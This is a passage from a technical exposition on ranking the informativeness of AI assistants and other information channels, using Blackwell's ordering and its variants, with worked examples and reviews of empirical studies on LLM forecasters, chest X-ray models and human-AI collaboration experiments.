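To turn the first checker into the second, ordinary noise would have to change "low" to "high" one time in six to match the second checker's results for sound parts, and keep "high" two times in three to match its results for badly faulty ones. But that noise would produce "high" for 5/12 of the slightly faulty parts, instead of the second checker's 1/3. State-dependent noise can match all three rates by changing one in six "low" answers to "high" for sound parts only, and one in three "high" answers to "low" for faulty parts only. Both changes make the answers more misleading, so the second checker is a monotone quasi-garbling of the first.

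Someone who gains 2 by scrapping a badly faulty part and loses 1 by scrapping any other gets 0.25 with the first checker and 0.125 with the second. A repair shop that wants only the slightly faulty parts prefers the second checker. If it earns 1 for correctly saying whether a part is slightly faulty, it gets 1/2 with the first checker and 13/24 with the second. Its problem isn't monotone, because it wants the parts in the middle and not those at either extreme.

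Kim proves that the better channel is at least as valuable in every problem that is monotone for users of the worse one. The converse also holds if the problems include every threshold test on the state and are monotone for users of both channels. Lehmann's condition and Kim's are equivalent if higher answers from the better channel are always more favorable in Milgrom's sense. Without that assumption, Kim's condition still ranks every channel above its own garblings, but Lehmann's can fail to. Kim's condition also covers actions with several parts, such as a seller's menu of prices and quantities.

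Kim notes that Ian Jewitt had shown that, under the same assumption, Lehmann's ordering amounts to comparing the states two at a time by Blackwell's standard. In the plant-diagnosis example, the second system was a garbling of the first for every pair of states but not for all three together. So if we order the states as disease B, healthy and disease A, everyone with a monotone problem does at least as well with the first system. The gardener who preferred the second system has a problem that isn't monotone, because it involves treating the diseases at the two ends of the order alike and the healthy state in the middle differently.

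Lehmann's ordering therefore requires someone to put the states in order and to know that users' problems follow that order. This may be reasonable when the question is how severe a fault is, but there may be no order to use when the question is which species a mushroom belongs to.

Börgers shows that with two states, considering only monotone problems ranks no additional pairs. He calls a problem monotone if every action pays at least as much in one state as in the other. The quiz player's problem is not monotone, because guessing "edible" pays only if the mushroom is edible and guessing "poisonous" pays only if it is poisonous. Subtracting 1 from everything the player earns when the mushroom is poisonous makes the problem monotone, because guessing "edible" then pays 1 or −1 and guessing "poisonous" pays 0 in both states.

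With an even prior, the subtraction lowers the value of every channel by 0.5, so it can't change which one the player prefers. A large enough subtraction makes any two-state problem monotone, so if all recipients with monotone problems agree on a ranking, everyone else does too. The same holds under Kim's definition of monotone, which includes all threshold recipients, because they determine the full ordering when there are two states. The brake maker and the person with a threshold of 0.8 are both threshold recipients, so C and D remain incomparable.

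### Recipients with two options

*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) proposes an ordering that doesn't require the states to be in order. We attach a number to each state, such as the cost of each kind of fault, and the recipient can calculate the expected value of that number after each answer. One channel ranks at least as high as another in the *linear-Blackwell order* if, for every choice of numbers, its expected values are a mean-preserving spread of the other's.

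This comparison covers every recipient with two actions. Suppose acting is worth b(s) in state s and not acting is worth 0. The recipient acts when the expected value of b is positive, so their expected payoff is the average of a convex function of that single number. Chen proves that one channel ranks at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as valuable in every two-action problem. Bertschinger and Rauh had already proved this for channels with finitely many answers.

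Chen shows that a problem with more than two actions breaks up into two-action problems when the actions lie on a line and, for every belief, the expected payoff rises up to the best action and falls after it. Choosing how many hours to spend servicing a machine may be such a problem, but choosing which of three components to keep is not, because no component is between the other two.

The engineer from the earlier example faces that choice. Exactly one of the three components is faulty, and keeping a sound one gains 1 while keeping the faulty one loses 5. One checker always clears one of the two sound components, so the engineer can gain 1 every time. Another checker identifies the faulty component 99% of the time and otherwise gives no answer. With that checker the engineer averages 0.98, because a random choice in the remaining 1% of cases has an expected payoff of −1.

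Blackwell's ordering therefore leaves the pair unranked, while Chen's ordering ranks the 99% checker first. Chen's would still rank the checker first at the original 50%, and with ten components, one time in nine would be enough. This ranking is correct for people with two options but wrong for the engineer, although the engineer loses little with the 99% checker.

Chen's ordering is the same as Blackwell's when there are two states, so it doesn't rank C and D. The two orderings also agree when the dominating channel has finitely many answers and none of them is redundant. Chen's ordering can therefore rank more pairs than Blackwell's only when there are at least three states and the dominating channel has some redundancy, like the "nothing to report" answer of the 99% checker.

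### A guaranteed share of the benefit

We can also loosen the ordering by keeping every recipient but requiring less for each one. A channel's *benefit* to a recipient is how much it raises their expected payoff above what they would get without an answer. *Weighted Garbling* studies when one channel guarantees every recipient at least some fixed fraction of another's benefit.

Suppose one checker says nothing half of the time and is otherwise right 75% of the time, while a second always answers and is right two thirds of the time. With an even prior, the quiz player does better with the second and someone with a threshold of 0.7 does better with the first, so neither dominates. But a user of the first can imitate the second three quarters of the time by keeping every answer, replacing half of the silences with a coin toss and ignoring the other half. The resulting answers are right two thirds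 of the time, as the second checker's are. The first checker therefore gives everyone at least three quarters of the second's benefit. The quiz player gains 0.125 from the first and 0.167 from the second, which is exactly three quarters as much, so no higher guarantee is possible.

In general, D is a *weighted garbling* of C if there are weights γ(y) of at least zero and a noise matrix M such that

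$$D(z\mid s)=\sum_{y}\gamma(y)\,C(y\mid s)\,M(z\mid y)$$

The weights change how often each of C's answers counts, but they can't depend on the state. If β is the smallest possible value of the largest weight, then C provides at least 1/β of D's benefit in every decision problem, and no larger fraction holds for all of them. In the example, the informative answers have a weight of 4/3 and the silences 2/3, so the fraction is 3/4. Blackwell's ordering is the case β = 1. A linear program can find β.

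For channels with finitely many answers, C guarantees some positive fraction of D's benefit exactly when the convex hull of C's posteriors contains D's posteriors. This is the same check that did not prove dominance earlier, but it is sufficient here. Neither C's hull nor D's contains the other, so neither checker guarantees any share of the other's benefit. The brake maker, for instance, gains nothing from D.

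This ordering can favor a channel that rarely helps, so it is less informative than the fraction of the benefit that a channel guarantees. The assistant that identifies one mushroom in ten with certainty and otherwise says "don't know" ranks above the 80% assistant because its posteriors of 0 and 1 are more extreme. But it guarantees only a sixth of the 80% assistant's benefit, and the quiz player gets no more than that, gaining 0.05 instead of 0.3.

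The ranking makes more sense for people who can wait. Suppose a buyer sees a new part every day, each equally likely to be sound or faulty, and has to choose one by some deadline. The checker that is often silent lets the buyer wait for a part that is 75% likely to be sound, while the checker that always answers never raises that probability above two thirds. If waiting does the buyer no harm and the deadline is far enough away, the checker that is often silent is better.

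*Weighted Garbling* proves that its ordering applies generally to situations like this one, with a changing state and a single irreversible choice. The result requires that no answer rules out a state, that neither channel's posteriors lie on the edge of the other's hull, and that the starting belief is not too extreme.

### The largest possible loss

A guarantee can also limit how much anyone loses. Lucien Le Cam, a statistician, measured how far one channel is from dominating another by how closely its garblings can approach the other. The *deficiency* of C relative to D is

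$$\delta(C,D)=\min_{M}\,\max_{s}\;\frac12\sum_{z}\Big|\sum_{y}C(y\mid s)\,M(z\mid y)-D(z\mid s)\Big|$$

For each noise matrix, we compare C garbled by that noise with D in every state and record the largest discrepancy. The deficiency is the smallest value we can get by choosing the noise. A deficiency of zero means that D is a garbling of C.

To imitate D, a user of checker C should leave every pass alone and keep each flag with some probability a. The user then flags a fraction a of the faulty parts, where D flags 1/2, and a/2 of the sound parts, where D flags none. The discrepancies are 1/2 − a and a/2, which both equal 1/6 when a is 1/3. Changing a in either direction makes one of them larger, and turning passes into flags doesn't help, so the deficiency of C relative to D is 1/6. By symmetry, the deficiency of D relative to C is also 1/6, with noise that leaves every flag alone and keeps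 each pass with probability 1/3.

Deficiency limits the loss from having the wrong channel. If all payoffs are between 0 and 1, then for every prior and every decision problem

$$V(D)-V(C)\le\delta(C,D)$$

A recipient with C can add the best noise and then act as they would with D. In each state, the probability of any set of actions then differs by at most δ from what it would be with D, so the expected payoff also differs by at most δ. Some recipient loses exactly δ. A quiz player who thinks only a third of the parts are faulty scores 5/6 with D and 2/3 with C, which is 1/6 less. A player who thinks two thirds are faulty loses 1/6 by having D instead of C.

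C and D tie by this measure, but many incomparable pairs don't. The checker that is right 99% of the time in each state doesn't dominate the one that flags one in a thousand faulty parts and never a sound one, but its deficiency relative to that checker is only 0.00001. The second checker's deficiency relative to the first is about 0.49. Someone choosing for strangers could take the 99% checker and know that nobody would lose more than a hundred-thousandth of the range of their payoffs by not having the other one.

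The weakness of this approach is that we need to know the range to turn a deficiency into a loss. If the difference between a user's best and worst outcomes is worth $10 million, a hundred-thousandth of it is $100, and a sixth of it is nearly $1.7 million. The informativeness gap, a related measure of the largest advantage one forecaster can offer over another, has the same weakness.

### Decisions about a whole population

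In *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal 2025), the recipient learns how often a channel gives each answer across a whole population, rather than getting one answer about one case. They don't know how common each state is, so they consider every distribution of states that fits the observed frequencies and judge each action by its worst expected payoff over those distributions. Rosenthal has in mind someone who must decide whether to give a treatment to everyone, using data that leave some relevant facts unobserved.

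One channel is *robustly more informative* than another if this recipient does at least as well with it in every decision problem. Rosenthal proves that this holds exactly when multiplying the first channel's table by some matrix, possibly one with negative entries, gives the second channel's table. Equivalently, any two distributions of states that produce the same answer frequencies under the first channel also do so under the second.

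In one example, Rosenthal ranks a pair that Blackwell's ordering can't. In terms of machine parts, the first checker labels half of the badly faulty parts "bad" and half "doubtful", half of the slightly faulty parts "doubtful" and half "fine", and all of the sound parts "fine". The second labels every badly faulty part "bad" and everything else "other".

For a single part, neither checker dominates. The second always shows whether the part is badly faulty, while the first leaves this unclear when it answers "doubtful". But the second never separates slightly faulty parts from sound ones. For a large batch, the first is better because it gives the shares of both badly and slightly faulty parts, while the second gives only the share of badly faulty ones. With the first checker, the share of badly faulty parts is twice the share of "bad" answers, and the share of slightly faulty parts is twice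 the amount by which the share of "doubtful" answers exceeds the share of "bad" ones.

This ordering ranks more pairs because of the subtraction. When we tried to turn C into D, the equations required a probability of −1/2, which ruled out garbling. Here that solution is acceptable, so each checker is robustly more informative than the other. In a large batch, either checker's flag rate is enough to work out the other's. For example, if C flags 60% of the parts, then 20% are faulty and D would flag 10%.

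However, the ordering ignores how noisy each answer is. It ranks a checker that is right 51% of the time equal to a perfect one, because the frequencies of their answers reveal the exact share of faulty parts in both cases. This works for someone making a single decision about a whole population, but it doesn't help a person who has one answer about one mushroom.

### Bits and messages

The simplest ranking would use a single number. Mutual information is an obvious candidate because garbling a channel, which adds noise to it, never increases its mutual information. But any single number ranks or ties every pair of channels, so it cannot represent an ordering in which some pairs are incomparable.

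When the number ranks an incomparable pair, some recipients will do better with the lower-ranked assistant. With an even prior, the cautious mushroom assistant carries 0.311 bits and the 80% assistant 0.278, yet the quiz player does better with the 80% assistant. Recipients can also disagree about which is better when two assistants tie, as C and D do at 0.311 bits.

Mutual information can rule out dominance in one direction, because a channel that carries fewer bits than another at the same prior can't dominate it. Which channel carries more bits can depend on that prior. If a third of the parts are faulty, C carries 0.252 bits and D carries 0.317, and the two figures swap if two thirds are faulty.

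Channel capacity avoids this dependence because it is the largest mutual information over all priors. It also never increases under garbling, and it is 0.322 bits for both C and D. In communication, capacity is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can send messages through the channel with as few errors as they like. The sender can reach this rate because they choose the inputs. With an AI assistant, nobody chooses the input, which is a fact such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Lämmel and Shikhman remark that comparing capacities doesn't fit into a framework of decisions.

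Claude Shannon proposed a partial ordering of channels in 1958. One channel includes another if we can produce the second by recoding the inputs of the first as well as adding noise to its outputs. This makes sense for sending messages, because a sender who knows that a line garbles one symbol can use a different one. For answers about the world, however, recoding the inputs means changing the facts before the system examines them. If we swap faulty and sound parts before C inspects them, and then swap "flag" and "pass" in its answers, we get D. The same swaps turn D into C, so each checker includes the other and Shannon's ordering ranks them equally.

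Lämmel and Shikhman prove that with two equally likely states and two answers, no group of recipients has preferences whose agreement matches Shannon's ordering. C and D include each other in that ordering, so everyone in such a group would have to be indifferent between them. This excludes anyone for whom one kind of mistake is worse than the other, leaving only people like the quiz player and those for whom the answer makes no difference. But these people are also indifferent between C and a checker that is right 75% of the time in each state, and neither of those includes the other.

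Lämmel and Shikhman extend this negative result to some larger tables. They get a theorem like Blackwell's only when they allow random mixtures of recodings and redefine usefulness to match.

### Many independent answers

Blackwell asked in 1951 whether several answers from one channel could dominate the same number from another when single answers were incomparable. Several authors later found examples where they do. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens. One channel *dominates in large samples* if, for every large enough n, n independent answers from it dominate n from the other.

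*Supplement to “From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences”* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. One checker is unsure half the time and right in seven eighths of the remaining cases. The other always answers and is right three quarters of the time. The quiz player's scores with an even prior are as follows.

| Answers from each | Often unsure | Always answers |
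|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.877 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 0.896 |

The checker that is often unsure falls behind again at three answers, because a majority vote works better with an odd number. But once there are enough answers, everyone does at least as well with the often-unsure checker, whatever their payoffs. Mu and colleagues found a similar pair of channels, in which two answers from the first dominate two from the second, but three from the first don't dominate three from the second.

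The general condition uses *Rényi divergences*, which measure how strongly a channel's answers tend to favor the true state over the false one. If s is the true state and s′ the other, then for any positive t other than 1 the divergence is

$$R_t(s)=\frac{1}{t-1}\,\log\sum_{y}C(y\mid s)^{t}\,C(y\mid s')^{1-t}$$

At t = 1, the divergence is the limit of this formula, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of t put more weight on the rare answers that favor the true state most strongly. The divergence of n independent answers is n times that of one answer, so repetition never changes which channel has the higher divergence.

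Mu and colleagues prove that one channel dominates another in large samples exactly when it has the higher divergence in both states and for every positive t. The theorem requires the channels to be *bounded*, meaning there is a limit to how strongly any one answer can favor either state. It also requires the strongest evidence for each state to differ in strength between the two channels. Under these conditions, the divergences also determine whether some independent third source could make the first channel dominate.

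The theorem fails without the second condition. Suppose we give both checkers an extra, very rare answer that favors a fault by 100 to 1. If it is rare enough, the checker that is often unsure still has the higher divergences. Now suppose a recipient acts only if n answers together favor a fault by more than 100^(n − 1) to 1. All the answers, or all but one, must then be the rare one. When exactly one is a different answer, this recipient gains a third more from the checker that always answers. That checker's ordinary flag is weaker evidence, favoring a fault by 3 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, and sound parts trigger it four times as often. But faulty parts trigger it nearly twice as often, which for this recipient outweighs the extra false alarms. Such a recipient exists for every n, however large.

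The first condition can be relaxed, because only the dominated channel needs to be bounded. This doesn't help with C and D, because neither is bounded. A pass from C rules out a fault, and a flag from D proves one. The two are in fact incomparable at every sample size. If C flags a part n times in a row, the odds of a fault are 2ⁿ to 1. Ten flags raise the probability to about 99.9%, but no number of flags makes it 100%, whereas a single flag from D does. C therefore never dominates D. By symmetry, D never dominates C, because no number of passes from D proves that a part is sound, whereas a single pass from C does.

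For every n, the brake maker still does better with n answers from C, and the person with a threshold of 0.8 does better with n from D, though from the second answer on, each further answer halves the brake maker's advantage. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith introduced a weaker ordering in 2002, in which the number of answers required can depend on the decision problem. It ranks almost all pairs of channels, but because these two recipients disagree for every n, it cannot rank C and D either.

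Large-sample orderings also require the answers to be independent once we know the state. Ten answers from the same AI system about one photograph may not be independent, because a misleading shadow can cause the same mistake every time.

No complete test for large-sample dominance is known when there are three or more states. Mu and colleagues identified necessary conditions on the likelihood ratios and conjectured that they were also sufficient. In September 2026, Liu disproved the conjecture using the two plant-diagnosis systems. The first system meets all the conditions, but n answers from it do not dominate n answers from the second for any n.

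Each answer of "B" from the first system multiplies the odds of disease B against healthy by 8/5, and the odds of disease A against healthy by 2/5. Each answer of "A" swaps these two factors. Their product is always 16/25, so after n answers the product of the two combined factors is (16/25)ⁿ, whatever the answers were. If we plot the combined factors against each other, every result the first system can produce after n answers lies on one curve. The curve bends the same way throughout, so a weighted average of different points on it is never on the curve.

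An answer of "B" from the second system multiplies the same odds by 6/5 and 8/15, and the product is again 16/25. After n answers of "B" in a row, the second system's result is therefore on the same curve. Adding noise to the first system's answers can only average its results, so it can reproduce this one only if the first system reaches exactly the same point. With m answers of "B" out of n, that would require

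$$8^{m}\,2^{\,n-m}=6^{n}$$

The left side is a power of 2 and the right side is divisible by 3, so they cannot be equal. Someone does better with the second system no matter how many answers people collect.

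## What have comparisons of real AI systems found?

Researchers have compared a few real AI systems by standards close to Blackwell's, mostly on questions with two possible states. Among four language models that forecast rain and Bitcoin prices, hardly any pair could be ranked exactly, but most pairs could be ranked if we ignore small losses. Among five models that read chest X-rays, one did better than the others at every threshold, though no one reported testing whether chance could explain the result. Experiments with human users show that how much people gain from a system can differ greatly from how much its answers make possible.

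### The largest advantage one forecaster can offer

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider a company that must choose which of two forecasting models to offer, without knowing what its customers will do with the forecasts. They define the *informativeness gap* of one model over another as the largest advantage in expected payoff that the first can give anyone. To keep the gap finite, they consider only decision problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two states. A quiz player who earns 1 for each right answer is at this limit, so a gap of 0.05 means that such a player could be right up to five percentage points more often with the first model.

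Every pair of forecasters has two gaps, one in each direction. If both forecasters are calibrated, one dominates the other exactly when the other's gap over it is zero. For calibrated forecasters C and D, the gap of C over D is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(C,D)=2\,\max_{0\le t\le 1}\big[A_C(t)-A_D(t)\big]$$

where A(t) is the area under the distribution function of the forecasts from 0 to t, the quantity in Blackwell's own two-state test. The 2 comes from the limit on payoffs. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the slope of a recipient's best expected payoff can go from −1 to 1 at most. The recipient who gains most from having C makes this whole change at a single threshold, which is twice the bend of an ordinary threshold recipient.

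We can work this out for the two fault checkers by treating each one's posteriors as its forecasts. C's forecast is 0 a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, while D's forecast is 1/3 three quarters of the time and 1 otherwise.

| Threshold t | Area for C | Area for D |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

C's largest lead is 1/12, at a threshold of 1/3, and D's is also 1/12, at a threshold of 2/3, so each gap is 1/6. With an even prior, the gap between calibrated forecasters always equals Le Cam's deficiency, which was 1/6 for this pair. For example, a person would lose the full 1/6 by having D instead of C if they get 2/3 for replacing a faulty part, −1/3 for replacing a sound one, −2/3 for keeping a faulty one, and 1/3 for keeping a sound one. They average 1/3 with C and 1/6 with D.

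Real forecasters are rarely calibrated, so Feng and colleagues extend the gap to people who believe whatever probability they see. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their formula for forecasters F and G then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Gap}(F,G)=2\,\max_{t}\Big(E\big[(t-y)\,\mathbf 1\{p_F\le t\}\big]-E\big[(t-y)\,\mathbf 1\{p_G\le t\}\big]\Big)$$

Each expectation is the average payoff of someone who bets against the event whenever the forecast is t or lower, winning t if the event doesn't happen and losing 1 − t if it does. An evaluator can estimate this average from just a list of forecasts and outcomes, without working out how often the event follows each possible forecast.

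In this version, a forecaster can lose because its answers are less informative or because its figures mislead people who trust them. But a miscalibrated forecaster doesn't always lose to a calibrated one. In one of the paper's examples, it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the rest, it says 49% when the chance of rain is 51%, or the reverse. Everyone who trusts it still does at least as well as with a perfectly calibrated forecaster that always says 50%.

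### Forecasts of rain and Bitcoin prices

Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For the two weather questions, each model received the temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and air pressure, and gave the probability of rain on that day or on two days running. For the eight Bitcoin questions, it gave the probability that the day's closing price would rise by at least a certain amount, from $100 to $3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%. The most common of these rises happened on 49% of days and the rarest on about 6%. Each of the six pairs of models was compared on all ten questions, making 60 comparisons.

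Two forecasters count as comparable at a given tolerance if the smaller of the two gaps is within it. At zero tolerance, comparable pairs were rare. More than 80% of pairs were comparable at a tolerance of 0.05, and essentially all were at 0.1. In nearly 60% of pairs, one gap was within 0.1 and the other was above it, so one model was clearly the safer choice. In most of the rest, neither model could give anyone an advantage of more than 0.1 over the other.

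Whether a tolerance of 0.1 is small depends on the user. This tolerance allows the quiz player to be wrong on ten more questions in every hundred. C and D would still be incomparable at this tolerance, since both of their gaps are 1/6.

The rain forecasts of Gemini and Qwen show that a ranking with a tolerance can favour one model even though some people would do better with the other. Gemini had the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (0.232 compared with 0.252, where lower is better). Qwen had the slightly smaller calibration error (0.358 compared with 0.365). Gemini was better for people who act only when the chance of rain is high, and Qwen was better for people who act when it is low. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215, at a threshold of 0.65, and Qwen's was 0.082, at a threshold of 0.23. Feng and colleagues favour Gemini because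 its largest advantage is greater, and choosing this way limits the worst loss. But a farmer who covers the hay at a 23% chance of rain should still choose Qwen.

For the $100 rise in Bitcoin, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had nearly equal Brier scores (0.283 and 0.284) and calibration errors (0.164 and 0.168). Their gaps differed more, at 0.118 for Gemini over GPT-4o mini and 0.042 in the other direction. The gap can therefore distinguish models that have nearly the same Brier score and calibration error. However, always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either model's score here and slightly better than Qwen's for rain. Many users who trust the two models' Bitcoin forecasts might therefore do better to ignore them.

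The calibration errors for rain also mean that the stated probabilities were off by about 36 percentage points on average. A user who knew each model's record could correct for much of this error, and might then rank the models differently. The experiment doesn't measure how often the four models are comparable in Blackwell's sense, which assumes that users make such corrections.

### Recalibration can make forecasts less useful

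A company that recalibrates such figures before passing them on may not fix them. Feng and colleagues tried six common recalibration methods on each of the 40 combinations of model and question. They fitted each method on 45% of the cases and used the other 55% to measure the gap of the original forecasts over the recalibrated ones. This gap was above 0.05 in nearly half of the combinations with temperature scaling and in roughly 30% with histogram binning. The method that did best, scaling binning, fits a smooth correction, then sorts the corrected forecasts into groups.

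Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same number, which moves all of them towards 50% or all of them away from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a price an 80% chance of rising on days when the true chance is 60%, and a 40% chance on days when the true chance is 10%, and both kinds of day are equally common. The best single correction by the usual fitting criterion changes these forecasts to about 70% and 44%. The average calibration error falls from 0.25 to 0.22, because the first forecast improves by more than the second gets worse.

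Suppose a trader buys whenever the forecast chance of a rise is at least 42%, and each purchase scores 0.58 if there is a rise and −0.42 if not. With the original figures, the trader buys only on the better days and averages 0.09. With the recalibrated figures, the trader buys every day and averages −0.07. As with the exaggerated mushroom forecasts, no information has been lost, and the trader does worse only because they take the recalibrated figures at face value.

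Histogram binning sorts forecasts into groups and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. This is a garbling, so it can hurt even users who know exactly what the method does.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding the gap as a penalty when fitting the corrections. This reduced the losses, most clearly for temperature scaling, although they chose the penalty's weight separately for each question.

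### How much can a sample show?

The Bitcoin prices cover about 400 days. If two models' forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold near 0.5 on 30% of those days, the standard error of the estimated gap at that threshold is about 0.03, which is large compared with a tolerance of 0.05. Feng and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as much data. They report confidence intervals for the Brier scores and calibration errors but not for the gaps.

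Taking the maximum over all thresholds also biases the estimates upward, because it selects the threshold where luck helped a model most. If two forecasters were equally good for everyone but made their mistakes on different days, both true gaps would be zero, yet both estimates would usually be positive. Some of the pairs that couldn't be ranked at zero tolerance may be like this, so the experiment can't show how rare exact dominance is.

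A sample can count against dominance if the supposedly better model does worse at some threshold by much more than sampling error. Confirming exact dominance is harder because the two curves meet at thresholds of 0 and 1, and near these ends even a tiny error can make them appear in the wrong order. Rare answers also make it harder. For example, a 99% accurate checker doesn't dominate one that flags one in a thousand faulty parts and never flags a sound one, but a sample of 400 parts, half of them faulty, has only about an 18% chance of including even one of those rare flags. A large enough sample can show that nobody in the population it represents would lose more than a stated amount.

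### Five models that read chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues used many more cases, training five image models to detect heart problems on 12,228 chest X-rays and testing them on another 12,229. All five models scored similarly on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve (about 0.76 to 0.78). To see whether one model was better for every payoff, they compared the five at thresholds between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01.

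One comparison of five models found that VisionTransformer is more informative than the other four in Blackwell's sense, and that Inception v3 is less informative than the rest. The test measured what each model adds for someone who already has the radiologist's report, so the ranking could be different for someone who relies on a model alone.

The comparison doesn't account for sampling error. Guo and colleagues describe no confidence intervals or significance tests for the differences at individual thresholds, yet ranking VisionTransformer first requires it to outperform four other models at about a hundred thresholds each. With over 12,000 images, large differences would be convincing, but the models' overall scores were close together. The ordering summarizes this test set reasonably well, but a second set of X-rays might not fully reproduce it.

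The estimates also depend on the method used to turn data into posteriors. In a separate check on the X-ray task, Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the images themselves, measured by the Brier score, and got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with a method that combines many decision trees. A model's single probability is much easier to turn into a posterior than a whole image, so the error in comparing the five models should be smaller, but Guo and colleagues don't say how small.

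### Equal accuracy, different help

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model that adds more to what people know helps them more. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so people could make little use of them.

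One model used all six features, with some noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two were then almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%, but the first added more to guesses people had already made. Guo and colleagues estimate that ideally combining it with those guesses would reduce the error by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for the second. The unknown state is a price, so the threshold test doesn't apply, and these figures are for one payoff only.

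In practice, the first model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.99 to 6.50, and the second by 5.96, with an interval from 5.68 to 6.24. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for several tests). How the model presented its prediction mattered more, as the reductions in error show:

| What people saw | Model with six features | Model with four features |
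|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| Prediction and each feature's effect on it | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| The same, with the features that add most to human guesses highlighted | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

The model with more additional information did better than the other model only when the display highlighted where it added information. Without the highlighting, the other model did slightly better, although the intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues interpret the overall result as support for choosing the model with more additional information, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the last row.

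Other experiments also suggest that people leave much of an AI's information unused. Guo and colleagues looked at four tasks in which 1,088 people saw an AI's confidence and could revise their own. The drop in people's squared error was between 12% and 37% of the drop the AI could have produced for someone already making ideal use of their first answers. In another experiment, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Measured by the Brier score, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information, and people's unaided judgements captured about 15%. After seeing the AI's predictions, people reached only about 30%, although they could have matched the AI's 65% by copying it.

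*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the deepfake data, found that the clue people missed most was a flickering face. This clue would also have added the least to the AI's predictions, which suggests that the AI had already made good use of it. Seeing the predictions only partly helped people use the clue.

### One model, three displays

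The two models in the house-price experiment had different information. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a paper from November 2026, describes an experiment that kept the model the same and changed only how it expressed its confidence. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each one, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no help.

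The AI was an image model that was about 94% accurate. It was trained on people's probability judgements, so its own probabilities were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. A third of the participants saw these original probabilities. Another third saw a recalibrated version, in which over 80% of the figures were at most 10% or at least 90%. The rest saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast", depending on whether the original probability was above or below 50%.

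The recalibration multiplied the log-odds of every probability by the same number, so anyone who knew that number could turn either set of probabilities into the other. The two displays would be equivalent in Blackwell's ordering without rounding to the nearest percent, which turns both 99.6% and 99.9% into 100%. Without rounding, both would also dominate the one-word display, which would be a garbling of each.

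Only the original probabilities improved people's calibration in the final phase. That group's calibration error, measured as the average squared difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell by 0.020, with an interval from 0.011 to 0.030. It hardly changed in the other two groups. The original probabilities were themselves less well calibrated than the recalibrated version, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.005.

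The likely reason is that the participants started out far too certain. When participants who saw the original display said 90%, the true frequency was about two thirds at the start and about 77% by the end. The cautious AI showed less certainty, which participants could copy. The recalibrated AI was right to be nearly certain, but the participants were not good enough at the task to be that confident themselves. An ideal recipient could have learned the same from either display.

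The paper also uses Blackwell's ordering to examine how the participants' own judgements changed. People could have improved either by becoming less certain about every cell or by learning which cells are hard to classify. Recalibrating each person's earlier and later judgements removes the first kind of change, so any remaining spread in the later judgements must come from the second. The later judgements were only barely more informative than the earlier ones, with no obvious difference between the three groups. Participants therefore seem to have learned little from the AI beyond its general caution. This comparison was exploratory, was not part of the registered plan, and relies on looking at plotted curves rather than on a statistical test.

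The experiment covers one visual task, one model and one session, so we don't know whether the improvement lasts. The best display may also depend on its purpose. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI helping them exaggerated its confidence, which is the opposite of what helped these participants learn.

### From two states to open-ended answers

The threshold tests in these studies compare numbers, while most people get text from an AI system. Feng and colleagues instructed their weather-forecasting models to return only a short structured answer, with no written reasoning. The gaps therefore rank the models only under that restriction, and the ranking might change if the models could reason first or explain themselves. The only free text in the X-ray comparison came from the radiologists, and a rule-based program reduced each report to "positive",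 "negative" or "uncertain" before the test.

We could still apply the threshold test to two assistants that write about a topic such as skin rashes. We would choose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rash is infectious, and estimate the probability of infection from each assistant's text. If one assistant were at least as good at every threshold, the ranking would hold only for people who care only about whether the rash is infectious.

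If an assistant does worse than another on infection at some threshold, it can't dominate the other on any more detailed list of diagnoses either. One yes-or-no question can therefore rule out a ranking that holds for everyone, but no number of such questions can establish one, as we saw with the engineer who had to keep one of three components.

We need accurate probabilities even to show that the first assistant doesn't dominate the second. This requires a minimum value for the second assistant's texts and a maximum for the first's, but a calibrated predictor supplies only minimums. We can calculate the maximum when we know exactly how the texts were produced, as with the template memos that Dai and colleagues used, but not when an assistant writes freely about real patients.
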